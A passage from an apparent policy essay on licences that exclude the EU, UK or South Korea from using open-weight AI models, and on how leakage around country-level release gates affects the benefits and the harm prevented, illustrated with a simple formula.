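A developer can also publish weights for everyone but give only some people permission to use them. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under terms that withhold the rights to its multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Both models in the release were multimodal, so the exclusion covered both.

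The exclusion doesn't apply to people who only use a product that someone else built with Llama 4. A start-up in Paris couldn't build a chatbot on the model, but Parisians could use one that an American company had built on it.

Tencent's terms for HunyuanVideo, a video-generating model from December 2024, are broader. They don't apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea, and they forbid using the model or anything it produces in those places. An American on a business trip to Paris could run Llama 4 on a laptop without breaking Meta's territorial rule, but running HunyuanVideo there would break Tencent's. Showing a client in Paris a video made with HunyuanVideo in New York would also seem to be a violation.

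Baidu's licence for ERNIE 5.5, from November 2026, excludes the same three places. Its earlier models had no such limit. TechNode's *Baidu open sources ERNIE 4.5 series models including multimodal MoE architecture* (2025) reports that Baidu released ten ERNIE 4.5 models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Apache 2.0 applies worldwide and is irrevocable, so a company in Seoul can keep using ERNIE 4.5 even though the licence for ERNIE 5.5 excludes it.

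Regulation is a plausible reason for these exclusions, but that is an inference. Meta blamed European regulation in 2024 for withholding earlier multimodal models, and it may have had the same reason for Llama 4. The timing fits for Baidu, since South Korea's AI law took effect and the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models between ERNIE 4.5 and ERNIE 5.5.

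AI safety law can't easily explain the whole list, though. The UK has no such law, and Tencent excluded South Korea more than a year before the Korean law took effect. All three places have strict data protection laws, which might explain it better.

A licence like this does more to limit the developer's legal exposure than to keep the model out. Under the Commission's guidelines, a clear exclusion can shift duties under the AI Act to whoever brings the model into the EU. The developer doesn't have to stop anyone from downloading the file, and would rarely know if someone in the EU was running it.

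Companies with lawyers and hosting firms with a reputation to protect are the most likely to obey a licence that bars a model's use in France. So a hospital in Lyon may have to do without the model, while a criminal with enough computing power can ignore the licence. Anyone recording launch dates then has to decide whether to count the model as released in France, since the criminal could use it from the first day but the hospital could not.

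### What leakage does to a gate

Leakage reduces what people lose when a developer launches elsewhere first. If a quarter of the use that would have taken place in the gated country still happens, residents lose at most three quarters of the benefit of early access. But the Italian evidence suggests that individuals working on their own computers get more of the remaining benefit than employees of large organisations.

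The gate also protects residents less. Let *d* be the harm that use inside the country would cause during the review, *f* the harm that reaches it from users abroad, and *q* the share of the domestic harm that leakage lets through. During the review, the gate prevents

(1 − *q*)*d* out of a total of *d* + *f*

If foreign users cause half of the total harm and a quarter of the domestic harm still occurs, a country block prevents 37.5% of the total. Keeping out every resident would raise this only to 50%, because the block does not prevent harm from users abroad.

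The share of harm that gets past a block is probably larger than the share of users who do. Someone planning a cyberattack has a stronger reason to get around the block than someone who wants help with a letter, and is less worried about breaking a provider's terms.

How well a block protects a country depends largely on the type of harm. A block in France protects French patients fairly well from a chatbot's bad medical advice, because most of the victims are the chatbot's users. It protects less well against a model that helps criminals break into computers, because a criminal in another country can use it to attack a French hospital as soon as the model is released there.

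The review can still be useful after it ends. If French testers find a dangerous fault in a model that the developer runs itself, the fix will also reach users in other countries and people who got around the block.

Researchers have estimated only some of these effects: changes in programmers' output, analysts' use of AI, scientists' use of ChatGPT and interest in bypass tools. None of the studies measured what share of a blocked country's users got around the block, so *q* is unknown even for Italy. They also didn't measure how much harm a block prevented or how much harm came from abroad, so the 37.5% is only an illustration.

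A host-country gate could make cyberattacks more damaging for a time. From day 0, attackers abroad could use the model to find weaknesses in a French hospital's software, while the hospital's security staff obeyed the rules and waited until day 30. The government could reduce this risk by giving trusted users access during the review.
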